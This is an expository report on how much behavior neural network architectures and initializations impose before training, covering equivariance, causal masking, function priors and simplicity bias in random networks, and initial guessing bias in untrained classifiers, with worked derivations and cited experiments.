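# How much behavior neural architectures impose before any training

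## Architecture, starting weights and what it means to impose behavior

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and puts out another list, such as a score for each possible label. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match a collection of examples. The weights almost always start as random numbers. Even with random weights, the network computes a definite function of its input. That function is usually useless, but the network's layout has already ruled out some functions and made others more likely.

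How much a network's architecture determines its later behavior is partly a practical question, because engineers want to choose a design that suits their data. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) describes that choice as still largely trial and error.

In this report, a network's architecture means its layers, connections, weight sharing and activation functions, but not the values of its weights. The initialization is the random distribution, including its scale, from which the starting weights come. A random seed is the number that fixes one draw of random choices, such as one set of starting weights. An untrained network is one that still has its starting weights.

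### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and another adjustable number called the offset, and passes the total through an activation function. (Most papers call the offset a "bias", a word that already has another meaning in this subject.) The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, tanh, maps every total to a value between −1 and 1. Without activation functions, extra layers would not expand what the network can compute, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, stacks layers of these units and connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

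A convolutional network, a design made for images, has far fewer connections. Each unit receives only a small patch of the image, and all the units in a group apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, to their own patches. For a 32-by-32 grayscale image, a fully connected layer with an output of the same size needs about a million weights, while a convolutional layer with one 3-by-3 filter needs nine.

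The sharing of weights has an exact consequence. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call a layer Φ equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer first and transforming its output afterwards: Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x). Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change at all. For an image f and a filter ψ, the output of a convolution at location x is

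(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x).

Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). After renaming the summation variable, the sum becomes Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the old output at x − t, so the output also shifts by t. This argument does not depend on the values in ψ, so it holds for random filters as much as for trained ones. It fails for rotations because the filter does not rotate with the image.

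Real convolutional networks only partly keep this property. Most of them shrink the image by keeping only every second value, and *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) illustrates the problem with a small example. Keeping the larger number from each successive pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

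Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, fixed this by having the network choose the sampling grid whose values have the largest total energy. They also made the image wrap around at its edges. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their version of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, gave an image and its shifted copy the same label 100% of the time, compared with 90.88% for the ordinary version. The modified network reached 100% even before training, which is very strong evidence that the property comes from the architecture. With ordinary edges, the figure fell to about 95%, so the guarantee depends on the details of the architecture, and using convolutions is not enough to provide it.

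Transformers, the design behind current language models, work on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, and attention layers move information between positions. An attention layer computes three new vectors from the vector at position i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

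A causal mask adds −∞ to the score whenever j comes later than i. This makes the share of every later position zero, so each position depends only on itself and earlier ones, as it must in a model that learns to predict the next token. *StableMask* (2024) writes the shares for the whole sequence as Softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M), where M is the mask.

The mask also affects how a transformer handles order. Unmasked attention is equivariant to reordering, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A network with unmasked attention therefore needs an extra signal for each token's position. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention lacks this symmetry. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) found that one masked layer with random weights was enough to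 make vectors at neighboring positions more similar than vectors at distant positions, although the pattern vanished when the starting weights were unusually large.

Finally, a residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output F(x), so that information can bypass the layer unchanged. Transformers place one around each attention layer and each of the small MLPs that alternate with the attention layers.

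### Five sources of a trained network's behavior

Architecture and initialization are set before training, which adds data, an objective and an optimizer. The objective is the quantity that the optimizer reduces, such as the error in predicting the next token, sometimes with a penalty on large weights. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on a random batch of examples from the data. Adam, a popular alternative, also adapts the step size for each weight.

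Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, divide the process more finely, with separate entries for batching, regularization and training time. Their experiments give a good reason to keep the sources separate. They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 many times, varying the scale of its starting weights. Under SGD with small steps, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every version fitted more than 99.5% of its training examples. Under Adam the spread was 4.3 points. The architecture and data stayed the same, so neither explains the gap, and the starting scale explains it only in combination with the optimizer. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more generally that different optimizers can lead the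 same network to qualitatively different solutions.

Most of this is called inductive bias, which Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. Inductive bias leads a learner to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. Every learner needs some, because the training examples do not determine the answers for other inputs. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that any learning algorithm will generalize better on some kinds of data than on others.

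Architecture is therefore one of several sources of inductive bias, and researchers have not always separated it from the others. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that earlier work on networks' preference for simple functions confounded the effects of architecture with those of gradient descent. They instead studied networks with random weights, which excludes the effects of the optimizer, objective and training data. This still doesn't separate architecture from initialization, because random weights must come from some initialization.

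### Four strengths of imposition

To say that an architecture imposes a behavior can mean several things, and they differ greatly in strength.

An architecture imposes behavior most strongly when no choice of weights lets it compute a given function. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) study a task in which the network receives a shuffled sequence and an exact description of the shuffle, and must restore the original order. They prove that a transformer made of causally masked attention layers cannot do this reliably for any shuffle that moves at least one item, whatever its depth or weights. Undoing such a shuffle requires moving at least one item from a later position to an earlier one, which the mask prevents. Without the mask, two layers are enough.

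Two masked layers are also enough if blank "scratch" tokens follow the input, because those final positions can use everything before them. The proof covers a simplified transformer without MLPs, but adding MLPs would not let earlier positions use later tokens, because the mask prevents it.

Training cannot overcome a limit of this kind. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes this point using Bayes' rule, under which no observation can raise the probability of a statement whose prior probability is zero.

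Researchers disagree about whether hard limits are desirable. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes a convolutional network as an MLP with some weights removed and others forced to be equal, and argues that a soft preference for the same pattern would usually work better. Wilson cites experiments in which soft preferences for a symmetry did about as well as exact constraints when the data had that symmetry, and much better when the data had it only approximately. Transformers trained on images can even become more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks, whose downsampling steps break the built-in guarantee. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models, that in large networks the limits on what they can represent matter less than the preferences within those limits.

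Such preferences can already be present in random weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, start with the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and when the weights are drawn at random, some functions turn up more often than others. The probability that a function f turns up is its function prior, P(f). For a small enough network, one can estimate P(f) by drawing the weights many millions of times and counting how often f appears. If P(f) tends to be higher for functions with short descriptions, the network has a simplicity bias. A high P(f) means that f is common among random networks, but this alone does not show that training will produce it.

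Architectures also differ in which functions training reaches sooner. Bencomo and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks had to sort characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each, so random guessing would score 5%. After one update from random weights, a convolutional network and an MLP scored nearly the same, 7.4% and 5.6%. After ten updates, they scored 40.3% and 14.9%. After 200, when progress had stopped, they scored 73.6% and 28.5%, and a transformer scored only 11.9%.

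Bencomo and colleagues then gave the same architectures starting weights and step sizes optimized beforehand on many similar tasks. After a single update, the transformer now scored 89.6% and the MLP 75.3%, compared with 94.9% for the convolutional network. Much of the transformer's poor earlier performance was thus due to its random starting weights. Some of the difference between architectures remained. When the preparatory tasks came only from ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still scored 89.8%, while the transformer dropped to 55.4%.

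In the weakest case, a behavior appears by accident with one random seed, and the architecture has not imposed it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Researchers who trained only one copy could therefore have reached very different conclusions about what BERT learns, depending on which copy they got.

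The effect is milder in larger-scale training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Apart from two runs, models of the same size had similar average accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the makeup of the training batches. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) cites earlier work in which starting weights and data order contributed equally to such variation.

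Training each architecture from several random seeds helps separate the architecture's effect from luck. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) does this for a block-pushing task, with five independently trained pairs of networks, each pairing an equivariant network with an ordinary MLP. On orientations absent from training, the MLP's error grew by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees, while the equivariant network's error changed by between −3.8 and +0.3 degrees. Five runs are not many, but the two ranges do not overlap, so luck with one seed is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

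A wide spread in behavior across seeds can itself be evidence about an architecture. McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favor one of many equally attractive solutions. If they are right, the architecture explains why runs differ, but not which solution a particular run reaches.

### A threshold unit worked by hand

A single unit can show most of these distinctions. Suppose it takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. There are four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions from these inputs to ±1. The initialization draws the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b independently and uniformly from [−1, 1].

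The unit cannot compute XOR, one of the 16 functions, which is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. When the inputs are equal, the two possible sums inside the unit are b + (w₁ + w₂) and b − (w₁ + w₂), which add up to 2b. XOR requires both to be negative, so b must be negative. When the inputs differ, the two possible sums also add up to 2b, but XOR requires both to be positive, so b must also be positive, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the unit cannot compute the negation of XOR.

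The other 14 probabilities follow from P(A > B + C) = 1/6, where A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If A has the value a, the pairs (B, C) whose sum is less than a fill a triangle of area a²/2. Averaging that area over all values of a gives ∫₀¹ a²/2 da = 1/6.

The sizes |w₁|, |w₂| and |b| are three such numbers, and at most one of them can exceed the sum of the other two. With probability 1/6, |b| exceeds |w₁| + |w₂|, and the output is always +1 or always −1 whatever the inputs, with probability 1/12 each. With probability 1/6, |w₁| exceeds |w₂| + |b|, and the output copies x₁ or reverses it, with probability 1/12 each. The same holds for |w₂| and x₂.

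In the remaining half of cases, any two of the terms w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and b together outweigh the third, so the output is the sign that most of them share. If both weights and the offset are positive, the function is OR, which gives +1 unless both inputs are −1. If the weights are positive and the offset is negative, it is AND. The eight combinations of signs are equally likely and give eight different functions, all AND or OR with some inputs possibly reversed. Each function therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.

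| Functions | Number | Probability of each, b from [−1, 1] | Probability of each, b from [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constants | 2 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Copy or reverse one input | 4 | 1/12 | 1/36 |
| AND and OR types | 8 | 1/16 | 1/36 |

If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would have probability 1/16. Each function of the AND and OR types has exactly this probability. XOR and its negation are less likely, and the six simplest functions together are more likely by the same total amount.

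The last column shows the effect of a different initialization. With the offset drawn from [−3, 3], |b| exceeds |w₁| + |w₂| with probability 2/3, so constant functions make up most of the function prior. The zeros don't change, because they come from the architecture. All the other numbers also depend on the starting distribution. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found that in single units with more inputs, too, more variance in the offset strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same output.

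The coding of the inputs also matters. Mingard and colleagues mostly use inputs of 0 and 1 with no offset, and such a unit with two inputs outputs 0 for every input with probability 1/4. With inputs of +1 and −1 and no offset, the output can't be constant, because flipping the signs of both inputs flips the sign of their weighted sum.

Suppose a crude learner draws random weights until the unit fits three examples, in which (+1, +1) gives −1 and both mixed inputs give +1. Two of the 16 functions fit these examples, XOR and the negation of AND, and they differ only on (−1, −1). The unit cannot compute XOR, so the learner always ends with the negation of AND. The architecture therefore determines the output for an input that no example covers.

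If the examples instead give +1 for (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) and −1 for (−1, +1), two functions again fit. One copies x₁ and has a prior of 1/12, and the other is of the OR type and has a prior of 1/16. The learner ends with the copy in 4 cases out of 7. This preference is mild, and the result of any single run still depends on the seed. With the wider offset, the two priors are equal and the preference disappears, although the architecture is the same.

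SGD moves step by step from one starting point rather than drawing weights at random until something fits, so it may reach the two functions in a ratio quite different from 4 to 3. Nobody can list the functions and check in networks with billions of weights. For each body of evidence, it therefore matters whether the experiment found a hard limit, a bias in the function prior, a head start in training or a chance result of one random seed, and whether the effect lasts through training.

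## The functions that random networks tend to compute

To count functions directly, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. Two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each lie between the inputs and the output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a list of 128 outputs describes a function completely. There are 2¹²⁸ possible lists, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and with suitable weights the network can produce almost all of them, so hard limits on what it can compute matter little here.

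They drew the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and estimated the function prior P(f) by counting how often each list of 128 outputs appeared. The prior depends on the map from weights to functions, which they call the parameter-function map.

Many functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. With the functions ranked from most to least frequent, the probability at rank r was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). This formula has no adjustable constants, and it gives the most common function about 1.1% of draws. If it also holds for functions too rare to appear in any sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

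### Why the frequent functions are simple

The natural measure of a function's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that prints its list of outputs. A very short program can print 128 zeros, while a program for a list without any pattern has to contain the whole list. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so researchers estimate it by compressing the list of outputs.

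Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version of Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind many file-compression programs. It reads the list from one end and cuts it into pieces, adding a piece to a dictionary each time it finds a new pattern, so repetitive lists produce few pieces. The estimate is the average number of pieces from reading the list forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. The two constant functions get the lowest value, 7.

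Every frequent function turned out to have low complexity. The probabilities stayed below a ceiling that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, had derived for a wide class of maps from random inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

In practice, the compression estimate is used for K(f). The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function, so each extra bit of complexity lowers the upper bound by the same factor, 2^a.

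The bound follows from a counting argument, slightly simplified here. If a function has probability 1/1,000, at most 1,000 functions can be at least that probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. The function is therefore among the first 1,000 in a list ranked by probability. If it is number 613, the instruction "work out the probabilities for this network and take number 613" identifies it, and any number up to 1,000 takes ten bits. The instructions for working out the probabilities are the same for every function and are short because the network's layout is easy to describe. A probable function therefore always has a short description.

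The formula is only an upper bound because a function can have a short description without corresponding to many settings of the weights. Levin's coding theorem, an older result about universal computers running random programs, does give a lower bound. The shortest program for an output is itself one of the possible random inputs, so the output must appear at least as often as that program. Random weights are not programs in a general-purpose language, so networks have no such guarantee.

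Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, apply the same bound to the shapes into which random RNA sequences fold. Two shapes have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer shape needs several isolated bonds that RNA does not easily form. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats an abundance of such simple but rare outputs as a sign of simplicity bias.

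These exceptions can't have much total probability. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis show that all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to an unknown constant factor. For ten bits, that is about 0.2%. A random draw will therefore usually give a function fairly near the ceiling, even if many functions lie far below it. Their tests on a single unit and a small two-layer network roughly agreed.

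As Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2019, the bound shows that any strong bias must favor simple functions, but not that a bias exists. A network equally likely to compute any of the 2¹²⁸ functions would also satisfy the bound, since no list of 128 outputs needs a description much longer than 128 bits. The bound also depends only weakly on the network, so it can't explain differences between architectures. Establishing that a bias exists and explaining those differences both require results about networks themselves.

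### A theorem about single units

Mingard and colleagues proved one such result for a single unit with n inputs of 0 or 1 and no offset, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights can follow any distribution in which changing the sign of a weight does not change how likely it is. Let t be the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs for which the unit outputs 1. Then every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

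The case of two inputs shows why. Suppose that w₁ is larger in size than w₂. The input (0, 0) always gives 0, and the signs of the weights settle the other three:

| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Inputs that give 1 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3 |
| + | − | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2 |
| − | + | (0, 1) | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

The four sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different t, so each t has probability 1/4. The general proof shows that for any number of inputs n, once the sizes of the weights are fixed, the 2ⁿ sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different t.

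Although t is uniformly distributed, individual functions have very different probabilities. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128. The unit can compute seven functions that output 1 for exactly one input pattern, and together they also have probability 1/128, or 1/896 each on average. Far more functions output 1 for half the input patterns, but their combined probability is also 1/128. The unit is therefore biased towards individual functions that give the same output for nearly all input patterns, which Mingard and colleagues call low-entropy functions.

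Besides their bias towards low entropy, random networks often favored more compressible functions even among functions with the same t. The most frequent functions with t = 64 were more frequent than the most frequent ones with t = 47, because an even split allows very regular patterns, such as a list that alternates between 0 and 1.

### Random networks with very wide layers

For deeper networks, most of the theory relies on a simplification that holds when the layers are very wide. Each unit adds up many small random contributions, one from each unit in the previous layer, so by the central limit theorem the total follows a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution almost exactly. The totals for several different inputs are also almost exactly jointly Gaussian. For example, the outputs for a photograph and a slightly altered copy are two Gaussian numbers that tend to be close to each other.

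A random function is a Gaussian process if its outputs for every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If its average is zero, its kernel describes it completely. The kernel is a formula for the covariance of the outputs for any two inputs, which is roughly how strongly those outputs tend to agree. For a chosen set of inputs, let **K** be the table of these covariances and **y** a list of possible outputs. The probability density of **y** is then proportional to exp(−½ **y**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**y**). The kernel can be calculated from the network's depth, its activation function and the variances of its weights and offsets, without drawing any weights.

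The Gaussian process description is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but it can work well for layers with hundreds of units. Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and considered the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide them into two classes. They then drew random weights ten million times for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units each. The frequency with which the network produced each division closely matched that division's frequency under the corresponding Gaussian process.

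The same approach can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by counting. For training sets of 10,000 images, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that a random network gives every image its correct label. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the probability fell by many orders of magnitude. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that a simple target function has a comparatively large share of the prior, so finding a network that fits the data takes fewer random draws.

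De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used the Gaussian description to prove how insensitive random networks are to changes in their input. Their networks take a string of n bits, written as +1 and −1, and give one of two answers depending on the sign of the raw output. They measured insensitivity by how many bits one has to flip before the answer changes.

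In a wide ReLU network whose raw output has variance Q, flipping one of the n input bits changes that output by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes were independent, h flips would produce a total change with variance 4hQ/n. This reaches Q, the typical squared size of the output, when h = n/4. By this rough estimate, about a quarter of the bits have to flip before the sign is likely to reverse.

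De Palma and colleagues proved that the average number of random bit flips needed to change the network's answer grows in proportion to n, and in their simulations it was about n/3. Changing the answer takes far fewer flips if you choose the bits. For large n, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. For strings of 1,000 bits, that is about 5 well-chosen flips, compared with 330 random ones. For a function picked evenly from all possible functions, the averages are 1 well-chosen flip and 2 random ones, however long the string is.

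A function that changes its answer this rarely must be simple, but many simple functions change their answers often. The parity function, which indicates whether the number of 1s is odd, has a very short description, yet flipping any single bit changes its answer. The theorem implies that random networks compute parity with a probability exponentially small in n, which puts parity far below the ceiling.

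Mingard and colleagues proved that, in the same limit of infinite width, every additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards giving nearly all inputs the same answer, whatever the distribution of inputs. Depth can have the opposite effect with other activation functions. De Palma and colleagues note that in tanh networks with certain weight scales, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different answer still grows with n at the same rate, but the constant factor can shrink exponentially with depth.

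### Ordered and chaotic networks

This sensitivity to the weight scale arises because the scale determines whether a deep tanh network shrinks or amplifies small differences between inputs. With small weights, the difference shrinks from layer to layer, and physicists call the network ordered. With large weights, it grows, and the network is chaotic, so two nearly identical inputs can produce unrelated outputs. Tanh leaves small weighted sums almost unchanged but flattens large ones to nearly −1 or 1, so a unit with large weights behaves like a switch that a small change can flip. ReLU doesn't flatten large sums, and in a ReLU network without offsets, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a positive number, which never changes its sign.

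In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this transition in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* to vary the simplicity bias while keeping the architecture fixed. They returned to functions of seven bits and raised the weight scale σ_w from 1 to 8 in networks with ten tanh layers of 40 units each. The bias towards simple functions weakened steadily as σ_w rose, though it barely changed in ReLU networks.

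The bias was weaker at σ_w = 8, but the researchers still estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Even so, a random draw was much more likely to give a complex function than a simple one.

This happens because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is nearly what happened at σ_w = 1. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with 100 more bits of complexity would have a combined probability 2²⁰, or about a million, times higher. A modest weakening of the bias can therefore greatly change the typical function.

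"Simplicity bias" can therefore mean that a given simple function is more probable than a given complex one, which was true at every weight scale in these experiments. It can also mean that a typical random network computes a simple function, which was not true at σ_w = 8. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether neural networks are inherently biased towards simplicity comes from some papers measuring the first and others the second.

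The change also affected learning. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. When the target function was simple, the networks that started with σ_w = 8 made many more mistakes on the remaining inputs than the others did. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. Das and colleagues note that how closely training follows the function prior is a separate question.

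In tanh networks, the bias toward simple functions depends on the initialization as well as the architecture, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues write determines the prior. Changing only σ_w, the scale of the initial weights, was enough to move a tanh network from mostly simple to mostly complex functions. In ReLU networks, the architecture makes the bias nearly independent of this scale.

### Neural Redshift: a typical complexity for each design

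Teney and colleagues extended the comparison to many more architectures in *Neural Redshift*. Most of their networks take two numbers between −1 and 1 and return one number. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a 64 by 64 grid, and displayed the result as a grayscale image. Simple functions appear as smooth shading, and complex ones as fine texture or noise.

They measured complexity in three ways. One splits the image into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

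C(f) = Σₖ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A second measure does the same with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves, and the third is Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

Virtually all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth and weight scale. Other components changed this result in different directions:

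| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight scale |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine and bell-shaped activations | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | Keep complexity very low at any depth |
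| Multiplying internal values with one another | Raises complexity, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No effect |

Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values within a layer so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This cancels any overall change in the size of the weights before it reaches the activation function. Residual connections bypass the activation functions, whose repeated application would otherwise build up complexity.

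Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have no built-in preference for simple functions. Each architecture has a typical level of complexity, and popular components such as ReLU happen to make it low. To show that this level depends on the design, they built a network from waves with fixed frequencies and random strengths, and its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can make this network fit its training examples perfectly, but its predictions for other points are essentially random.

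The conclusion is consistent with the tanh results of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, because typical complexity describes the functions that random draws usually produce, not the relative probabilities of individual functions. *Neural Redshift* treats typical complexity as a property of the architecture, but in its own measurements it changes with the weight scale for tanh and sine networks. Assigning each architecture a single typical complexity makes sense mainly for ReLU networks and networks with layer normalization.

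In transformers, attention raises complexity by multiplying internal values with one another, while residual connections, layer normalization and GELU activations keep it down. Teney and colleagues tested the combined effect of these components in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, using its usual architecture but random weights. They started with one random token, generated 100 more by always taking the most probable next token, and measured how well the resulting sequence compressed. They repeated this 1,000 times for each version of the design, with new weights each time.

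The standard design produced relatively simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with SELU, tanh or sine made them more complex. Larger scaling factors in the layer normalization also raised complexity, and greater depth widened the differences between versions. These results largely match those from the small networks, although some of the curves had bends that Teney and colleagues could not explain.

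### Dependence on the setup

Compression measures Kolmogorov complexity imperfectly. A short program can generate the digits of π, for example, but a compression program finds no pattern in them. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and the share of inputs whose answer can change when one bit flips. The measures ranked some functions differently, but frequent functions scored low on all of them.

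This makes it unlikely that the bias is an artifact of Lempel-Ziv compression, but different measures of simplicity can still disagree. The parity function, for example, follows a very short rule. Its outputs, listed in numerical order of the inputs, begin 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and each doubling of the list adds a copy with every output reversed. Yet parity scores as high as possible on any measure of sensitivity to single bits. Random ReLU networks favor functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input, so a short description in words or code does not reliably indicate which functions these networks favor. The same caution applies to arguments that trained agents will tend to have simple goals.

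A single complexity score also leaves out much about the functions a network tends to compute. In the images of Teney and colleagues, different activation functions produced visibly different patterns that the scores did not capture. Matching a network's typical complexity to the task's helped it learn, but networks with some activation functions still failed.

The choice of weight distribution seems to have little effect on the function prior, at least for ReLU networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found very small effects when they compared Gaussian and uniform weights with several variances, and Teney and colleagues got similar results with Gaussian, uniform and long-tailed distributions. The distribution can still affect finer details. For the single unit without an offset, the probability of each t is the same for every symmetric distribution, but among functions with the same t, Mingard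 and colleagues found less simplicity bias with uniform weights than with Gaussian ones.

Training gives the distribution of weights a long tail of large values, so findings about random networks might not apply to trained ones. To test this, Teney and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, but networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations still computed more complex functions than they had before training. Complex functions in ReLU networks therefore require a precise arrangement of the weights, while in the other networks the size of the weights accounts for part of the complexity.

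The most heated objection concerns the tasks. In the *Peer Review File* for the 2025 paper, one referee called the seven-bit setting extremely unrealistic, said that nobody uses such networks in practice, and twice recommended rejection. Mingard, Rees and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen a simplified model, as physicists do when they study magnetism with the Ising model, a grid of interacting up-or-down spins. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results, and in a later round they included a network with 128 input bits that also behaved similarly. Two other referees supported publication.

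The reply deals well with the size of the network, but evidence about realistic inputs is less direct because nobody can count the functions on all possible photographs. Researchers look at how a random network labels a fixed sample of images and measure the labeling's complexity by its critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label would change if the image changed slightly. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the more probable labelings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by a random convolutional network had lower ratios. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found that raising σ_w from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer tanh network made complex labelings of 1,000 MNIST images much more probable, as expected from the seven-bit results.

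The evidence for language models is even weaker. The GPT-2 experiment measures repetition in generated text rather than the probability of each function, and always choosing the most probable token may itself increase repetition.

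## Which outputs and positions untrained networks favor

Random ReLU networks often give nearly all inputs the same answer, so a classifier can assign most inputs to one class before training starts. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024) demonstrated this in *Initial Guessing Bias* by drawing random weights many times for two small convolutional networks and testing them on CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and cats. One network had tanh activations and average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values with its average. It usually labeled about half the photographs as dogs. The other had ReLU activations and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. It usually labeled either nearly all the photographs as dogs or nearly none.

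Across all random draws, neither class is favored, because swapping the weights of the two outputs swaps the labels and gives an equally likely network. In a single draw, the architecture makes it likely that one class gets far more of the inputs than the other, and the random seed determines which class that is.

### How a classifier gets a favorite class

The last layer computes each class's score as a randomly weighted sum of the outputs of the units before it. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so its average output over the dataset is positive. The random weights combine these averages into a different total for each class, which gives one class a higher baseline score on every input. Tanh outputs average zero when the inputs are centered on zero, so no class has a higher baseline. Francazi and colleagues proved that in a wide network with one hidden layer, this bias toward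 one class appears exactly when the hidden units' average outputs differ from zero.

Their measure of the bias, γ, is the variance of a class's average score across random draws of the weights, divided by the variance of its score across inputs. For one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of pure Gaussian noise, if a unit's weighted sum is Gaussian with variance 1, its output has a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2. The numerator is then proportional to 1/(2π) and the denominator to 1/2 − 1/(2π), so γ = 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47.

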